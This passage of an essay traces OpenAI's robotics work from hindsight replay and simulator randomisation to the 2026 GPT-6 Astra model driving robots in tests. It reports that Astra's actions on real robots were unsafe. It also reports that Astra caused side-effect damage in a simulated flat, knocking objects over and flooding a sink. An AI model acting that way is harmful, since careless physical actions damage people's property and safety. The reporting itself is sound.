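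Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues found a simple way around this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017). The policy takes the state of the world and the goal g as inputs. After each action, the reward is 0 if the box is within a tolerance ε of the goal and −1 otherwise.

Suppose the goal is 20 cm to the right of the box, the tolerance is 7 cm, and the arm pushes the box only 10 cm. The box is still 10 cm short, so every step scores −1, the same as if the arm had never touched the box. The algorithm stores this attempt, then stores it again as if the goal had been the spot where the box stopped. In the second copy the movements are the same, but the steps score 0 once the box has moved 3 cm, because it is then within 7 cm of the new goal.

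The robot has now learned something about how to push a box 10 cm. Because the network takes the goal as an input, it can apply this to nearby goals, and later attempts will push the box further and extend the range of goals it can reach. Relabelling the goal is valid because the goal affects what the robot tries to do but not how the box responds. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

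Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a simulated Fetch arm three tasks: pushing a box, hitting a puck to slide it to a spot out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The standard algorithm solved none of them. With hindsight replay it solved all three almost perfectly, though sliding required a version that took its substitute goals from later moments in the same attempt. Basing the reward on the object's distance from the goal, a more traditional remedy, failed on every task. Sometimes the arm learned not to touch the box, because clumsy contact lowered its reward.

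To help the policy learn lifting, the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper, though they later found a way to do without this. They then ran the policy on a physical Fetch robot, with a separate vision network to locate the box, and it succeeded in two of five trials. The policy had trained on exact positions and failed when the vision network's estimates were slightly off, so they retrained it with random position errors of about 1 cm. It then succeeded in all five trials, but five is very few, since a robot that works 70% of the time would get five in a row about one time in six.

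### The October 2017 view

By October 2017 the group was randomising the simulator's physics as well as its appearance. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm had to push an object to a target on a table. During training, the simulator varied 95 properties, including the mass of the arm's parts, the object's friction and the delay between actions. The policy was a network with memory, so it could adjust its pushes based on how the object had responded over the last few moments, and networks without memory failed. Peng and colleagues reported that the policy, trained only in simulation, did about as well on the real arm.

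This was a change of approach. A year earlier, Christiano and colleagues had trained their correction on real data, and had written that policies designed to work across many possible worlds tend to do worse in the actual one. A policy with memory partly avoids this trade-off because it can adapt to the world it is in.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) addressed the other half of the problem, learning to act directly from images. The system has two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. In a simulator, the critic can use the exact position of everything, while the actor gets only the camera images that a real robot would have. The robot doesn't need the critic after training.

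OpenAI presented both results in *Generalizing from simulation*, the post in which it favoured randomisation over robot fleets and more realistic simulators as the route to a general-purpose robot. Randomising the physics made training three times slower, and learning from images made it five to ten times slower. The experiments support randomisation as a way of transferring a particular skill from simulation to a real arm. They did not compare it with the other two routes, and success at pushing a puck is weak evidence that randomisation would lead to a general-purpose robot.

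### How close was this to housework?

The demonstration closest to a chore took place in April 2017. The robot picked a can of Spam out of a small table of groceries and threw it in the garbage, according to Inverse, which called this "a fairly simple task". The other published experiments involved blocks, boxes, pucks and geometric shapes. Vice's *This Robot Can Learn a Task After Seeing You Do It Once* invited readers to imagine teaching the family robot to cook by preparing a meal in front of it, but none of the experiments involved food preparation, cloth, water or dirt.

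The group had not really started on Goal 2. Its robot stayed in one place and worked with rigid objects, whereas BRETT, though slow, had folded towels. Each of Tobin's detectors had to be trained on the shape and size of the object it would look for, and a home contains thousands of objects.

The group had made more progress on the general learning methods that the project was also meant to produce. Hindsight replay and randomisation did not depend on blocks, and could in principle apply to dishes. But OpenAI had also said that learning algorithms would have to become reliable, and reliability was still low. In the best-tested result, the robot succeeded in 38 of 40 grasps, or 95%. At that rate per dish, a robot would handle a load of 30 without a mistake only about one time in five.

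Welinder told Weights & Biases that the group had started with block stacking because it was the simplest problem in robotics, one that people had worked on for 60 years. They found that even picking up the blocks was pretty hard, he said, and decided they had to solve manipulation first. They chose the hardest version they could think of, a humanlike robot hand.

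## What became of the household robot?

By June 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing the robot hand rather than housework. Over the next year and a half, Sutskever and Altman sent Musk four forecasts about robotics, none of which mentioned household chores. The forecasts appear in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

### The forecasts and the hand

| Date and author | Forecast | Outcome |
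|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2017, Sutskever | Within six months, a physical hand will solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate Chinese balls | The hand turned a block in 2018 and solved a cube in October 2019 |
| 12 July 2017, Sutskever | Robotics "should be completely solved" within three years | OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020 |
| 20 July 2017, Sutskever | The physical hand will solve a cube in September | It did so 25 months late |
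| 17 December 2018, Altman | Demonstrations with a cube, a pen and Chinese balls by March 2019, then an attempt with two hands on two arms later that year | The cube came about six months late, and OpenAI does not seem to have published the rest |

The simulated hand had just solved a cube, which gave Sutskever a reason for the September 2017 date, though the date looks rash now. The real hand took another 27 months, so much of the delay probably came from transferring the skill from simulation to the real hand.

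The July forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" was much less accurate, as robotics is still unsolved in late 2026. The forecast comes from an email about how much money and computing power OpenAI needed, a subject that may have encouraged optimism. In the same sentence, Sutskever predicted convincing chatbots within three years. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a little over two years late.

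In 2018 the hand, which OpenAI called Dactyl, learned to turn a block to a requested orientation, and on 15 October 2019 OpenAI released a video of it solving a Rubik's cube. 宋 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* that the researchers trained it in a simulator that kept changing the friction, the objects' mass and other physical properties, an automated form of the randomisation they had used with the Fetch arm. They also put a glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a toy giraffe, and it kept going. VentureBeat put its training at 13,000 years of accumulated experience and its success rate at about 20% to 60%, depending on how scrambled the cube was. That is a remarkable result for a robot hand, but a household robot would need to be far more reliable.

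### Why OpenAI stopped in 2020

OpenAI ended its robotics research a year after the cube, but this became public only in 2021, through Zaremba's interview with Weights & Biases. A spokesperson then told VentureBeat that OpenAI had made the decision "last October".

Zaremba's main reason was that robotics had too little data. He said OpenAI's methods worked extremely well in fields with plenty of it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, had learned by predicting the next word in an enormous body of existing text, but nobody had a comparable collection of robot movements. Zaremba figuratively described the advantage of pre-training like GPT-3's as "100X cheaper IQ points".

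Zaremba saw two ways in which robotics might recover. Someone could find a natural way to collect a lot of robot data, or researchers could build video models as powerful as the text models of the day and then train them to handle objects. But a word carries a lot of information in a few bits, while a few frames of video require orders of magnitude more computation. The video models would probably also be so large that they would be hard to run in real time. He preferred fields with one or two obstacles, and robotics had several.

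He still believed in his team's approach and thought a company whose mission was robotics would have continued. OpenAI's mission, however, was AGI. If a robot was mainly a testbed for learning algorithms, as the 2016 post had suggested, OpenAI had little reason to keep it once researchers could make faster progress elsewhere. The spokesperson similarly said that reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's output supply the reward, was leading to faster progress in OpenAI's reinforcement learning research.

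VentureBeat also suspected commercial motives. Robotics takes a lot of capital, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and language models already had paying customers. Zaremba did not mention money, though someone at OpenAI had probably considered it. In a conversation released in January 2024, Altman told Bill Gates that OpenAI had started on robots too early.

### A second team and a humanoid

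OpenAI returned to robotics in 2023 by investing in the humanoid maker 1X. In 2024 it rebuilt a robotics team and announced a partnership with the startup Figure to develop AI models for humanoid robots. The partnership ended in February 2025, when Figure said it would develop its own models (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Fortune).

OpenAI then tried both routes Zaremba had described. In February 2025 it began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data. By January 2026 it had more than quadrupled in size and had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026). At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers assumed that their best approach to the models was to build on systems such as Sora, the company's video generator. To make a realistic video of a glass falling off a table, a model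 must have implicitly learned something about how glasses fall.

OpenAI also started developing its own humanoid robot, although in 2016 it had planned to buy one. Altman hoped to show it publicly for the first time in 2027. Around the start of June 2026, he announced OpenAI Robotics and advertised 19 jobs. In September, the company was offering some robotics recruits a base salary of up to $500,000.

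### The November 2026 reorganisation

On 13 November 2026, Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded the stand-alone team. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the larger Applied organisation under Brockman, now OpenAI's president. OpenAI still had a booth that week at CoRL, a robot learning conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty.

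In Chinese coverage, 宋 wrote that the team had lasted 166 days, counting from Altman's announcement, but the team Shao described dated from 2024.

OpenAI said it still intended to bring general-purpose robots into the world. It was trying to speed up its robotics work because its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had turned out to apply directly to robots, it said. Guanya Shi, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, took the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more use of a general model, like writing software or reading contracts.

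Shao also described pressure to cut costs. OpenAI had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter. It was trying to close a funding round and preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and the company had since dropped several projects, including Sora.

OpenAI's reason and the financial one could both be true, since a separate robotics model is an obvious thing to cut if a general model can do its job. The timing favours OpenAI's account, as Astra had come out only ten weeks earlier, on 3 September. OpenAI had left robotics in 2020 because language models were improving faster, whereas it dissolved the team in 2026 because those models had started to control robots.

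### What GPT-6 Astra can do with a robot

Language models had helped to run robots since 2022, but mostly as planners. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of Google's SayCan, in which a language model could work out that cleaning up a spill meant fetching a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the arm. In 2023 Google trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn an instruction and a camera image directly into gripper positions. Researchers call this type of model a vision-language-action model, and it became the standard for specialised robot models.

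Astra produces gripper positions without any such training. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra first wrote a program that connected to the robot, sent it position targets 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. For each attempt, Astra received the instruction, the arms' current state, and live images from cameras on the head and both wrists. It reasoned about the scene, submitted one to three seconds of movement, looked at the result and planned the next movement.

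Shortly after Astra's release, Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and its attempts improved with each sheet of paper. *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises a later, more systematic study by Nvidia, in which an agent running Astra succeeded in 74.8% of attempts on a simulated test of handling objects, compared with 51.0% for specialised models. That agent worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When Astra generated the movements directly, it scored 66.3%, according to 宋, still well ahead of the specialised models.

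*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked Astra above 40 publicly available robot policies on RoboDojo, another simulated test, but Astra succeeded in only 22.48% of attempts on average. The researchers had to halt their trials on real robots because Astra's actions were unsafe.

### How close is this to housework?

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the most thorough test on physical machines. A joint research team connected Astra to eight robots, from single arms to a humanoid. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. With one arm, it folded a cloth in 2 of 4 trials, though the team set no common standard for neatness. With a wheeled robot, it succeeded in 9 of 23 trials that required navigating and searching. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, which were spread across three robots.

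Plugs are hard for a robot because a few millimetres matter and it has to respond to contact as it happens. The *VICTR* pilot found the same weakness. Astra put a square piece on a peg in 20% of attempts and never completed a sorting task. *VICTR* concluded that specialised policies were still better at physical execution.

Astra is also slow. On the humanoid, it spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) mentions a test in which putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. Zaremba had foreseen a similar problem with very large models. Most simulators hide the delay because they pause while the model thinks. Failure in a simulator also does no damage, so the model can keep trying. On RoboDojo, the joint research team roughly tripled Astra's success rate by allowing ten times as many steps.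 A physical robot that keeps trying may overheat, hit the table or drop something that breaks.

The team therefore built a simulated one-bedroom flat in which time did not stop. They told Astra only what a resident might want, such as breakfast before leaving for work, and gave it no demonstrations. The runs were few, but the failures are very recognisable:

- While moving a book to tidy a desk, the robot knocked other things to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow.
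- It put the milk away, went off to carry fruit and left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes.
- It kept pushing the handle of a tap that it should have turned, and the sink overflowed.
- It decided correctly to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but by the time it had done so the egg was charcoal.

The harm at the desk closely resembles the harm in the vase example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the cause was probably different. Astra wasn't following a hand-written reward that left out the monitor. It seemed to lose track of everything except the object in its gripper.

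Progress since September has been fast. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6%. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. No model had spread out the shirt in 143 earlier attempts, so cloth is still hard for robots more than a decade after BRETT's towels.

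The test closest to Goal 2's "basic housework" is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published on 25 November 2026. Models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task, kept the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. It succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But across 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine.

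A household robot built on today's models could understand almost any request but carry out few of them. In 2017, no robot could understand such a wide range of requests.

### What roboticists think

Astra surprised many roboticists, but they were not convinced that it would replace their own models. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that its abilities had "kind of shocked people" but added, "Currently it's not very useful". Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought a single large model might eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too big to run on a robot. The robot would still need a small local model in case the internet connection failed.

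A mixed system may be the practical answer for now. The joint research team had Astra review the movements that a specialised model, π0.5, proposed on RoboDojo. Alone, π0.5 succeeded in 6.9% of attempts and Astra in 15.6%. Together they succeeded in 25.8% when Astra checked four movements at a time, and in 54.2% when Astra had also studied demonstrations of the tasks. The last arrangement used about seven times as much computation, measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

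Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, raised a different objection, which O'Shei relays from Fortune's report. Companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those particular sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. The objection may apply even more strongly to homes, which vary more than factories and have had few robots in them. However, Astra's main strength is coping with unfamiliar scenes without site-specific data. Which matters more will depend on how much of housework is knowing what to do and how much is knowing how particular objects, such as a tap, feel to handle.

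The roboticist Benjie Holson told Scientific American's Béchard that reliability and safety were the biggest bottleneck. A robot that folds a sock in a demonstration may fail with a different sock, table or lamp. Each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data, so days of collection become weeks or months.

Some companies are using data of this kind to develop home robots. Sunday, a startup whose co-founder Tony Zhao had worked at Google DeepMind and Tesla, says it has shipped more than 2,000 gloves that record how people move their hands. It uses the recordings to train Memo, a 1.7-metre home robot on wheels that runs for about four hours on a charge. According to The Rundown Robotics, Sunday planned to start beta tests in late 2026. Those tests would place robots with a few early users, and Memo would still be some way from an appliance that people can buy and rely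 on.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, is more optimistic. In October 2026 he said that robots might be able to tidy a room on command by the end of the year or in 2027. There are reasons for caution, since he sells robots and Sutskever was at least as confident in July 2017. But Wang had more evidence than Sutskever, who had only a simulated hand and a cube. Wang was judging from a general model that had already worked on Unitree's robots, choosing paints from a palette and rinsing the brushes with no extra training.
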